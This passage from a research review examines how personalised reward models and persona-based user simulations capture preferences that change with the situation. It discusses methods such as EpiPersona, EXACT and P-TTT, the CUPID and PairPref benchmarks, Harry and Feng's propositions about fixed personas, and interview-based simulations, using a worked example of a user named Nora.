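| One for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 32 for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 for similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 for similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The best combination adds about 3 points, but 32 scores for the user alone add nearly as much. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging out noise in the model's own analyses, which would help even if every user had the same preferences. Accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points when P-GenRM used only similar people's histories (last row), which is good evidence that it learns something about the individual. What it learns could still be a general taste rather than criteria that depend on the situation.

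The comparison most relevant to context is between personas written for each request and SynthesizeMe's fixed ones. The researchers made it with untrained models that received the persona in their instructions:

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no persona | 61.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed persona | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, persona for the request | 64.2% | 58.0% |
| o3, no persona | 64.5% | 56.3% |
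| o3, fixed persona | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| o3, persona for the request | 69.1% | 63.9% |

The adaptive persona did better in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.4 points. But the adaptive method also writes weighted criteria, and its instructions have a place for the user's stated wishes. PRISM records those wishes and Chatbot Arena does not, which may be why the largest gap is on PRISM. Even if the methods differed only in whether the persona changes, the comparison would not show whether the persona captured how this user responds to the situation or just what any user would want in it. Giving the model the same request with another user's past choices would help to show which.

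### Separating the stable from the episodic

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate a person's lasting preferences from the circumstances in which those preferences appeared. A language model reads each past choice and converts it into a vector meant to represent the lasting preference behind it. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest of a set of standard vectors, called codewords, that all users share. It uses 256 codewords for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena. The system combines the user's codewords with the current conversation, called an *episode*, and either writes a description of what the user wants or scores the responses directly.

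Replacing a vector with a codeword discards small differences, much like rounding a number, so a wish for concise answers at work and the same wish when shopping may end up as one codeword. But the discarded part may not be temporary. If few people share Nora's response to deadlines, the replacement may remove that too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on users and conversations it had not seen in training. A language model that judged PRISM responses using the written descriptions was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 56.3% with no information about the user. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.3 points either way. On Chatbot Arena the lead was about one point, with intervals of about four points either way. The version that scores responses directly reached 60.2% on PRISM with a small base model, two points above variational preference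 learning. With a larger base model it reached only 58.5%, and the lead was 0.3 points.

EpiPersona's accuracy was 4.3 points lower on episodes unlike any in the user's history than on familiar ones, while two methods that describe users in text dropped by 17.8 and 14.4 points. On the unfamiliar episodes, EpiPersona was about 5 points more accurate than the next-best method. A small drop is useful for a chatbot whose users keep raising new subjects, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have learned how a person's preferences carry over to new circumstances, or it may rely more on general tastes, which are a safe guess in any situation. A model that ignored the user's history should do no worse on unfamiliar episodes, unless those episodes were harder to judge in general.

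One of the study's own comparisons counts against adapting written personas to the situation. When a language model summarised each user's stable persona and then adapted the summary to the current episode, accuracy was 57.1% on PRISM and 61.0% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 57.5% and 64.1% for a stable persona alone. This seems to contradict the P-GenRM result, although the differences are within the margins of error. The results may differ because P-GenRM goes back to the user's actual choices for each request. If a summary records only that Nora likes blunt feedback, adapting it cannot recover what she chose on deadline days.

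### Reusing criteria from a similar request

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) keeps a separate record of each past choice, so the differences between choices aren't lost in a summary. For each choice, the method tries 42 descriptive words, such as "concise" or "empathetic", and selects three that, when added to the prompt, make a language model more likely to produce the chosen response and less likely to produce the rejected one. For a new request, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses that prompt's three words.

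With Llama 3.1 8B, this method predicted 66.6% of choices on PRISM, compared with 57.2% for the same model with the user's history in its prompt. It also did better than a version that used one fixed set of words per user. However, each run had only ten users, and Yu and colleagues split each user's pairs at random into training and test sets. PRISM often has several pairs from the same prompt, so the most similar past prompt may have been the test prompt itself, which could explain part of the gain.

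The examples of changing tastes could also be explained in other ways. One user chose a structured recipe for lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying, which Yu and colleagues present as a change in preferred style. But the rejected lasagne answer said only that there are many great recipes and that it depends on personal preference, so the user may have chosen the other answer just because it gave a recipe.

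### Models that read past choices directly

A simpler design puts the user's past pairs of responses into the model's prompt, labelled as chosen or rejected, and the model infers the user's criteria from them. This is called *in-context learning* because the model learns from examples in its input, without changes to its parameters. Singh and colleagues train a model to adapt to new users this way. In principle, such a model could find Nora's pattern, since her past prompts mention the deadlines.

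The label-reversal test checks whether a model uses the choices or only the text around them. Wang and colleagues trained two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on simulated users with four past pairs of responses each. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on some of these pairs. They kept an altered history only if every simulated user consistent with it would prefer the other response in the new pair, so a model that used the choices correctly should have changed its prediction every time. Only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed.

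The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53.3%, which suggests that it had memorised cases instead of learning to interpret users' choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on shortcuts such as which questions a user has asked before. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

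These models also averaged only about 55% accuracy on new pairs, so many of their "correct" predictions were probably lucky guesses unrelated to the history. The test is strong evidence that these small models had not learned to use the labels, but much weaker evidence about larger ones. An earlier workshop paper, *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, does report that off-the-shelf language models struggle to infer preferences from past feedback.

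Other experiments have found more sensitivity to the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), reversing all seven parts of a written user profile changed the accuracy of language-model judges by 7.26 points, while an empty profile changed it by 0.1. This is not comparable with the 14.05%, because accuracy stays the same when one prediction becomes wrong and another becomes right. *APeB* (2026) replaced each user's history with somebody else's of the same length. The three models were then about as accurate as they were with no history, and they were substantially more accurate with the real histories. Both results show that the models use information about the person, but not that they connect it with the situation.

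To help test whether a model has learned that Nora's preferences depend on deadlines, the experimenter could swap the labels only on the choices she made on deadline days. A model that had learned this should change its predictions for deadline days and keep its predictions for other days. If it had learned only her average taste, its predictions for all days would shift together.

### Writing choices into temporary weights

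Wang and colleagues' remedy, P-TTT, uses *test-time training*, which means adjusting some of a model's parameters while it is in use. For each user, P-TTT starts with a temporary copy of certain weights in the network and changes it once for every past pair:

W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the prompt together with the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. The list v represents a direction that the network associates with high scores, and η sets the size of the update. The update raises the scores of new responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove, for a single layer of the network, that reversing every label exactly reverses the update's effect on the difference between two responses' scores.

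Their formula also shows when P-TTT could learn Nora's pattern. In the one-layer case, the user's effect on a comparison is proportional to

[(k₁⁺ − k₁⁻) + (k₂⁺ − k₂⁻) + …] · (k_A − k_B),

where A and B are the new responses. Suppose each k has two numbers, one for bluntness and one for bluntness that suits the stage of the draft. With a finished draft and a week left, Nora picks the blunt comments, and k⁺ − k⁻ is (1, 1). With a finished draft due today she picks the gentle ones, and k⁺ − k⁻ is (−1, 1). The sum is (0, 2), the same weights that reproduced her whole table under reward factorisation. For an unfinished draft due today, blunt minus gentle is (1, 1), so the model correctly favours blunt comments by 2, in a situation where it has never seen her choose.

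If the network computes only the first number, her two choices cancel out and the model learns nothing. P-TTT is therefore a quick way to find a user's weights on features shared by all users, and it depends on those features as much as reward factorisation does. Given only their choices on finished drafts, P-TTT could not tell Nora from Lena any better than VPL could.

In the label-reversal test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its initially correct predictions. It was also more accurate than the best competing method on all three datasets, by an average of 3.94 points and a maximum of 5.85. The largest gain was on a dataset with two simulated users, each with one fixed aim, as in the VPL tests. The second dataset has four such users, and the third has 120, each with a fixed combination of ten existing reward models. None of these users change their standards with the situation, so the gains show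 that P-TTT is better at inferring which standard a user applies.

### Testing with held-out combinations of circumstances

Two benchmarks come closer to testing how preferences depend on context. In one, *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), simulated users hold opposite preferences in different contexts. For example, one researcher wants classical methods emphasised when writing with Dr Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr Park. None of the ten models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, exceeded 50% precision (the share of inferred preferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of real preferences that the model found). But each context is a single factor, and it has always appeared earlier in the user's history with the same preference. A model can therefore succeed by finding the right earlier conversation, without working out how circumstances combine.

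*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on pairs of cases that share a user's preference and request but differ in the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one case. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has enough credit for it in one version and can afford only coffee from an urn in the other. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote suitable answers to both versions in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They usually applied the preference in both. Scoring each pair as a whole is a good safeguard, because a model that always applies the preference would get half the single cases right but no pairs. However, the correct answers reflect what would be sensible for anyone with that preference, and two annotators agreed on them 99.25% of the time in a sample. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a model can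 recognise how one person's response to a situation differs from another's.

A test of person-context interaction needs real choices from the same person in several combinations of circumstances, with one combination hidden from the model. It could work as follows:

1. Choose two circumstances, such as the deadline and the state of the draft, and write pairs of comments that make the same criticisms bluntly or gently.
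2. Have each participant choose between such pairs several times in each of the four situations.
3. Give the model a participant's choices from three situations and have it predict the choices in the fourth.
4. Repeat this with each situation hidden in turn.

Ashkinaze and colleagues hold out combinations of values and surface features in a similar way. Simpler methods serve as baselines. Here are their predictions for Ines, Lena and Nora when the hidden situation is an unfinished draft due today. A positive number means the method predicts a preference for blunt comments.

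| | Ines | Lena | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Average of the other three situations | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Situations that differ in one circumstance | 1 and 1 | −2 and 2 | −2 and −2 |
| Adding the effects of the two circumstances | −1 | −2 | −6 |

A fixed persona conveys roughly the average preference, which is wrong for all three. Reusing criteria from the most similar situation, as EXACT does, is wrong for Ines and Nora and does not help with Lena. Adding effects means taking the preference for a finished draft due today, adding the one for an unfinished draft with a week left, and subtracting the one for a finished draft with a week left. This works for Ines and Lena, whose circumstances do not interact, but not for Nora.

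Nora's choices in the three visible situations alone cannot determine her choice in the fourth. A model could predict it only by using patterns learned elsewhere, for instance that people who want gentle comments both on outlines and on last-minute finished drafts tend to want blunt ones when an unfinished draft is due. A correct prediction would show that the model had learned an interaction, but it might not depend on Nora's history. If nearly everyone chose as Nora does, a shared model with information about the deadline and the draft would predict just as well. A test of personalisation therefore needs participants who disagree about the hidden situation, and the personalised model must outperform both that shared model and one that adds the user's average taste to the shared effect of the situation. Its accuracy should also fall when it receives another participant's history, as in APeB.

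With four choices in each situation, the test would need 16 per person, fewer than the median PRISM user supplies. One hundred participants would provide 1,600 choices to predict. An accuracy of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's choices are correlated. Repeated choices in the same situation would also show how consistent people are, and so how accurate predictions could be.

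The circumstances are harder to arrange. Participants can imagine that an application is due this afternoon, but they may then choose what they think they ought to want. Calm people also often overestimate how much criticism they would welcome under pressure. Researchers could check for both problems by repeating some comparisons with people whose applications really are due that day.

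## Whether a fixed description can represent responses to changing situations

A persona that records only Nora's average preference fails when the situation changes, and Harry and Feng argue that a longer one would do no better. They study simulated populations, in which a language model answers surveys or reacts to messages as thousands of invented people, each with a written persona. In one of their examples, a city tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. The simulated resident would ignore every alert if the persona included "distrusts authorities" and respond to every alert if it didn't.

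There is a proof that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce what is specific to a person's reactions to changing situations. The proof holds under its assumptions, but it depends mainly on an assumption about what the persona contains, and a fixed text can violate that assumption.

### The two propositions

Suppose a simulation stores a persona π for person p and receives a description X of situation c. Its output is f(π, X) + η, where f is the language model and η is random variation in the generated text. The first proposition is that the simulation's interaction term, the part left after removing the averages for the person and the situation, has the form

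R_sim(p, c) = g(π, X) + η,

where g is what is left of f after the same subtraction, and the noise is uncorrelated with g. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it holds for a language model of any size.

The second proposition compares this with the interaction term of the real person, which Harry and Feng split in two:

R_real(p, c) = m(p, c) + Δ(p, c).

Here m is the shift typical of people of the same type and demographics in that situation, and Δ is this person's departure from it. They make two assumptions:

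1. Once we know a person's type and demographics, the persona carries no further information about that person's departures.
2. The situation in which we observe the person carries no further information about them either.

The second proposition is that the covariance of R_sim and Δ is then exactly zero, so any resemblance between the simulated and real reactions comes from the type. The proof also requires that people are sampled independently and that the persona was written without reference to the situations used later.

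Nora and Lena show why this works. They agree about finished drafts but want opposite things for unfinished ones. For an unfinished draft with a week left, the preference for blunt comments is −2 for Nora and 2 for Lena, and on the last day the two values are swapped. If they are the only two people of their type, the type's average for an unfinished draft is zero on both days, so their preferences are also their departures from that average. If both have the persona "likes blunt comments when there is time to use them", the model has to predict the same number q for both when an unfinished draft has a week left. The average of q × (−2) and q × 2 is zero for any q, so a larger model would not change the result.

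Personas probably carry at least a little information about departures, so Harry and Feng add a bound. If the persona carries at most ε₁ of information about the departures, and the situation at most ε₂, then

|Cov(R_sim, Δ)| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is the largest size that either quantity can have. (Allowing both leaks at once takes a further assumption, that knowing the persona does not change how much the situation reveals.) They conclude that a small leak permits only a small correlation. But the leak has to be very small for the bound to exclude anything. Two quantities no larger than M can never have a covariance above M², and the bound reaches M² when the total leak is 1/8. The formula measures information in natural units, of which one bit is 0.69, so 1/8 is about 0.18 bits. A persona that merely distinguished Nora from Lena would carry one bit.

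### What the propositions leave open

The first proposition places no limit on how g combines the persona with the situation, as Harry and Feng say. The function g could reproduce Nora's whole table, including the interaction between the deadline and the draft, or represent something much more complicated. The only limit comes from the assumption about information.

A fixed persona can describe preferences that change with the situation if it includes the condition, as in "blunt, unless it is due today". Suppose one person has this persona and another person of the same type has "blunt, especially if it is due today". The model can make different predictions for them on deadline day, and both can be right, even though neither text changes.

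Harry and Feng sometimes argue that because a persona does not change with context, it "carries no information indexed by person and context". This does not follow. Elsewhere they concede that a persona made by selecting a person's own responses across contexts would contain the missing signal. Their proof still holds after this concession, but the claim that richer personas cannot help does not, because whether extra detail helps depends on what it describes.

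It is reasonable to assume that personas, as currently written, miss how a person's responses change with the situation. Departures from a person's usual behaviour show up only across several situations, and personas are usually written from demographics or a questionnaire, without observing the person in more than one. Some methods do look for this information. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) uses a language model to read a person's answers and write a narrative explaining them. Under one set of instructions, the model identifies the contextual variables that influence the person's attitude to privacy. Under another, it identifies what tends to override the person's usual judgement, such as excitement about a new feature.

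The alternative that Harry and Feng propose has the same limit. It stores a person's stable attributes and a set of identity states, such as parent or sceptic. A rule picks a state to suit the situation, and the language model acts it out. But the rule uses only the stored attributes and the situation, and everything stored about the person is as fixed as a persona. If the stored material contains no information about the person's departures, neither does the chosen state, and the covariance is again zero. Naming the state may make the model's task easier, but it adds no information about the person.

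A model can also fail to use information it has. The models that Lu and colleagues tested received both the user's preference and the situation. When they only had to choose among four prepared replies, they were right in both versions of a case for 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. Even on the pairs a model got right, its own written answers applied the preference in both situations 72% to 92% of the time. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, found that models which follow stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. Stating the exception with an explicit "unless" might help, since the model would not have to work it out.

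### How much 100 words can hold

A persona can hold only a limited number of exceptions. Suppose k yes/no circumstances could affect whether Nora wants blunt or gentle comments, and her preference in each combination of them is unrelated to her preference in every other. Recording her preferences then takes one bit for each of the 2ᵏ combinations, which is 32 bits for five circumstances and 1,024 for ten. Recording how strong each preference is would take more.

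Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, from how well people guessed the next letter of a text. The later estimates listed in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) range from 1.25 to 1.77. Language models now predict text better than those methods did. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 0.85 bits per byte, or roughly per character, for Wikipedia. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek find in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that the figure keeps falling as a model reads more context, up to about 10,000 characters, but a persona is much shorter than that.

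A hundred words is about 600 characters with spaces. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses 1 bit per character for written descriptions, which gives 600 bits, and Shannon's range gives 360 to 780 bits. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites a language model that needs 4.55 bits per word, which gives 455 bits. If we take 500 bits as a round figure, 100 words can easily cover five independent circumstances and can still cover eight, which need 256 bits, but cannot cover ten.

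Few people are likely to have 1,024 unrelated preferences about bluntness. Patterns with some regularity need much less room:

| Pattern over ten yes/no circumstances | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Each circumstance favours bluntness, favours gentleness or does nothing | 16 |
| The same, and each of the 45 pairs may also have an effect | 87 |
| The same, and each of the 120 groups of three may too | 277 |
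| An unrelated preference for every combination | 1,024 |

The first three would fit in 500 bits if the text had no redundancy, but ordinary prose has a lot. "Blunt, unless it is due today" uses six words to state one exception. An exception that names two circumstances might take eight, so 100 words hold about a dozen. Each identifies one of 45 pairs and one of two directions, which is 6.5 bits, so the dozen convey at most 78 bits. A 100-word persona in plain English could describe all ten single effects or a dozen interactions, but not all 45 pairs.

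A short text can still describe a complicated pattern if the pattern follows a simple rule, but not if it follows no rule. "Blunt if an even number of these ten circumstances apply, otherwise gentle" takes 12 words plus the list of circumstances, yet it makes the effect of each circumstance depend on all nine others. Nora's table is the same rule with two circumstances, a deadline today and an unfinished draft.

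A partial record can still be useful. If a text contained the right answer for 500 of the 1,024 combinations and the model guessed the rest, it would be right 74% of the time, assuming all combinations were equally common. It would do better if the text covered the situations that come up most often.

For now, the shortage of data is a tighter limit than the length of the description. The median PRISM user's choices can provide only 22 bits of information, and a 100-word description can hold more than twenty times that.

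### What existing descriptions carry

Even a long persona carries very little information if it is drawn from a small set. *The Average Patient* (2026) applies this reasoning to simulated psychiatric patients, whose answers can differ only through information in the persona or randomness in individual answers. A persona that names one of four severities of depression carries at most 2 bits, and one drawn from a library of 400 client descriptions carries at most 8.6. Across 17 language models, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. Having the model put a real patient's symptom profile into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews.

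Variation alone does not show that a simulated person matches the right real one. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using a survey that asked 2,058 people some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted each question's average answer and found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable. A person's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4 percentage points of this, and the other 54.8 were specific to the combination of person and question.

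A language model given a persona built from the person's other answers recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. This shows that ordinary personas contain some information beyond a person's overall average. It does not refute Harry and Feng's assumption, because some of that tenth may be typical of the person's type.

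How well the model recovered question-specific differences between people depended on the subject. On ten questions about support for policies, it recovered differences accounting for 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on the 29 questions outside that task, although people differed about as much on both. The model also left information in the records unused. A regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variance, compared with the model's 5.3%, though the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question.

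These were different questions, not the same request under different circumstances, so the study does not measure how well a persona captures something like Nora's response to deadlines. It does suggest that a persona helps most with the topics it covers.

Adding features to a profile does not make up for choosing the wrong ones. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used profiles written from people's behaviour in economic games to simulate new participants under new rules. Profiles with a single well-chosen feature predicted the spread of outcomes better than general-purpose personas did, and adding more features brought no clear benefit. Some features made the predictions worse than using no profile. The study compared whole populations, so it could have missed a feature that helped with only a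 few individuals.

### Harry and Feng's experiments

Harry and Feng tested three designs with the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The first used a fixed persona, the second added a mention of the situation, and the third, their alternative, used identity states. For the Chameleon data, the model rated how each Reddit user would come across on five personality traits.

| | Real posts | Persona only | Persona and forum name | Identity states |
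|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between people | 0.013 | 0.909 | 0.799 | 0.285 |
| Correlation with the person's own departures | – | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The 0.909 is almost inevitable, because the prompt in that design said only that the person was about to write a short post online. It was the same for all three of a user's posts, so only random variation could make one person's ratings differ from post to post. The 0.799 comes from a fairer test, in which the model knew which forum the post was for.

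Comparing either figure with 0.013 is still misleading because the real scores are noisy. The weak agreement between the two scoring methods suggested that 94% of the variance in these scores is error. If so, the measured share would be about 0.05 even in a population where stable differences made up 80% of the true variation. The identity-state figure is also an average of very different results. The result for extraversion was 0.023, close to the real 0.019, but the results for three other traits were between 0.49 and 0.59, and the result for neuroticism was −0.248.

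The correlations in the second row test the second proposition directly. They are near zero for the fixed personas, as the proposition predicts, but they are also near zero for the alternative. Harry and Feng note that the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it cannot rank the three designs. The alternative was unlikely to do better anyway, because it picks each state from the user's type and the forum, and a departure is by definition what the type does not explain.

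Harry and Feng's other test used a published survey. For *Guide on Selection of Optimal Motivational Themes* (2026), Harry, Cao and colleagues showed 829 Black adults in the United States one of four advertisements for a trial of grocery deliveries to lower blood pressure. Compared with an advertisement about contributing to science, one about lowering your own blood pressure did worse among people with high or low trust in health care than among people in between. The survey had three outcomes, so there were six coefficients for this difference, one per outcome at each extreme of trust, and all were negative. Harry and Feng simulated 6,632 people and counted how many of the six coefficients were also negative in the simulation. The fixed persona got 5 right, the persona with a sentence naming the advertisement's theme got 0, and the identity states got 2. Guessing would get 3 right on average.

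Neither the 5 nor the 0 is much evidence about fixed personas, because all six coefficients depend on the same comparison group, people with neutral trust who saw the science advertisement. Naming the theme raised that group's average rating of the advertisement's appeal from 3.09 to 3.49. If the average had stayed at 3.09, the coefficient for appeal among trusting people would have been about −0.23 instead of 0.17, and its sign would have matched.

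The real coefficients used as the target are also uncertain. Only three of the six were statistically significant, the confidence intervals were wide, and the analysis did not correct for the number of combinations tested. Each respondent saw only one advertisement, so the survey cannot measure how any one person's reaction changes.

Harry and Feng trace their design's failure to the rule that picks the state, under which low trust made the sceptical state more likely by the same amount for every advertisement. The language model responded strongly when it was told how the person saw the situation. By chance, 479 simulated people answered both as sceptics and in another state, and as sceptics they rated the appeal 1.76 points lower on a five-point scale. The design lacked a way of knowing how each person saw the situation.

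### From simulated behaviour to predicted preferences

The propositions apply to reward models with little change. The rating becomes the difference between two responses' scores, and the persona becomes whatever information the model receives about the user. If that information doesn't show how the user differs from others of the same type, a more flexible network cannot infer it. This holds whether the information is a sentence, a learned vector or a value profile. It also holds for *P-GenRM*, which writes a new persona for every request but bases each one on a stored record. Its advantage is that the record includes the user's own choices, which may come from different situations.

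The assumption about situations is less plausible for a chatbot, where users decide what to ask, than for an experiment that assigns the situations. If Nora asks for comments on an outline mainly when she feels stuck, a model can use the request as evidence of what she wants.

The experimental results apply less well to reward models, because they concern how people come across in writing or react to an advertisement, and neither determines which of two responses a person would choose. Harry and colleagues did test reward models in their work on the Chameleon data. They found that the models scored identical responses differently depending on the user's profile, and that some models favoured users whom others penalised. But if a profile shifts the scores of both responses equally, it does not change which response scores higher.

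A simulation of a population also has to reproduce how much people vary, whereas a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Harry and Feng exclude the shift typical of a person's type from their strictest measure, because a simulation can copy that shift without knowing anything about the individual. For a reward model, a correct prediction based on the type is just as useful as one based on the individual. If people who are easily discouraged generally want gentle comments close to a deadline, the persona "easily discouraged" is enough to predict this, without a separate exception for deadlines.

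A user's departure from her type matters only when it changes which response she prefers. Suppose people like Nora prefer blunt comments by 3 in some situation. If Nora's own departure is −1, she still prefers blunt comments by 2, so a model that ignores the departure picks the right response. If her departure is −4, her preference becomes −1 and the model picks the wrong response. A 100-word persona has room for only about a dozen exceptions, so it should list those that change the preferred response, starting with the ones that come up most often.

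## Experiments comparing short descriptions with fuller records of a person

A short persona can list the exceptions that matter most only if its writer knows them. Most personas are based on material less likely to reveal these exceptions, such as a few demographic facts or a paragraph of self-description. To test how much these personas convey, researchers give a model either a short text or a fuller record of the same person, then compare its predictions with the person's real answers.

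### A paragraph and a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared short descriptions with fuller records of 1,052 adults in the United States in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The November 2026 version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. Participants each wrote a brief paragraph about their background, personality and demographic details. They also each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and views on society, then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money.

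The model received one of these records and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey. The survey records excluded the questions being predicted, and the researchers dropped survey questions that duplicated the interview.

| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
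| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on the paragraph did no better than predictions based on demographics, and barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. They also matched a purely demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person's own answers.

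The paragraph and the demographics may still have contained useful information, because choosing the most common answer requires the sample's answers, which the model did not have. Park and colleagues also trained an open model on other participants' answers, and it reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Demographics therefore added about three points for a model that had learned how people usually answer.

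Length explains only part of the interview's advantage. The average transcript has 6,491 words. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the interview's lead over the paragraph. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, so the participants' way of speaking contributed little. The interviewer had asked about a wide range of subjects and followed up on the answers, whereas people writing a paragraph had to guess what was worth mentioning. But 1,300 words is still much longer than a paragraph, so a 100-word summary of an interview might not do as well.

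Richer records did not help with the economic games, where participants made choices such as how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with the paragraph, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Inconsistency in people's choices cannot be the main reason, because their choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90.

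Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how their social preferences interact with incentives. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among relatively self-interested people than among others. A general account of someone's life could easily leave out this kind of interaction between person and context. However, Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the simulated players too often chose the option that earned the most money, and richer records did not correct this.

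The survey result is still good evidence that a self-written paragraph is a poor substitute for a long interview. It is much weaker evidence about preferences like Nora's, because the survey asks for general attitudes and does not put the same request to a person under different circumstances. (Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after the data collection and first analyses.)

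### Where the description comes from

Researchers already had reason to doubt demographic personas. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as how toxic a social-media post is. Facts about the raters explained at most about 11% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 72% for how people voted in the 2012 US presidential election. Adding facts about the raters to a language model's prompt improved its predictions only modestly. The regressions used to calculate explained variance added up the separate effect of each fact, so they would have missed, for example, an effect of age that appeared only among people with certain political views.

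Short descriptions can do much better when they are based on a person's own judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a plain-language description of the values that would explain them. A second model then predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers train separate versions of the second model that are given no information about the person, their demographics, their value profile, or the ratings used to write the profile.

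They measure the *usable information* in a description z by how much it reduces the same logarithmic penalty that reward models minimise in training:

I(z) = L(no information) − L(z),

where L is the average penalty for people who were not in the training data. The share of information that a profile keeps is I(profile) / I(ratings). If the average penalty is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the ratings and 0.92 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%. The measure depends on which model makes the predictions. A coded message that listed all of Nora's preferences would contain no usable information for a model that could not read the code.

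Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information in each of the four larger datasets, which cover opinions on public issues, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. Demographics added little, except on the opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted many answers. Sorensen and colleagues also tried PRISM, but with only about 8,000 ratings the results were too noisy to conclude much from.

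The profiles worked when Park's paragraphs did not, largely because they were based on the same kind of judgement they were used to predict. Someone's toxicity ratings for several comments show roughly what they consider toxic, and the profile only has to describe that. Training the second model probably helped too, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because Park's trained model still did poorly with demographics.

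Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They built personas from film reviews, shopping histories and other surveys, then used them to predict how demographic groups would answer a new survey. On the General Social Survey, the predicted and actual distributions of answers differed by 16.9 percentage points with personas from film reviews and by 16.3 with personas from shopping histories. Giving the model a single demographic fact, such as a respondent's sex, reduced the difference to 15.1. Personas built from other answers to the same survey predicted new questions better as the number of those answers grew. The researchers attribute much of the outside data's poor performance to personas being assigned to the wrong demographic groups, so film reviews may still contain information about the people who write them.

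A profile can keep 70% of the usable information and still miss how a person's preferences change with the situation. On the opinion and toxicity datasets, Sorensen and colleagues found that sorting people into eight groups, each with a shared profile, worked about as well as giving each person their own profile, so most of the usable information in those datasets concerned broad types of rater. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where people's differences may be harder to sort into a few types.

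The measure is also an average, so it can hide rare exceptions. Suppose Nora has a week left for 95% of her requests, and her preference for blunt comments is 2. For the other 5%, the application is due today and her preference is −2. With no information about her, the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. A profile that conveys only that she picks blunt comments 84% of the time reduces the average penalty from 0.69 to 0.44. A complete record would reduce it to 0.37 if the model read it perfectly. The profile therefore keeps 79% of the usable information, but it leads the model to favour blunt comments on every deadline day, when Nora prefers the alternative.

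### Personas and past choices in reward models

Survey answers and toxicity ratings are not choices between chatbot responses. SynthesizeMe tests both kinds of description on such choices. For each past choice, a language model guesses which response the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices, and writes a persona from it. It can also select the most informative past choices and add them to the prompt as examples. Ryan and colleagues tested the persona and the examples separately and together, with Llama models of three sizes:

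| | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
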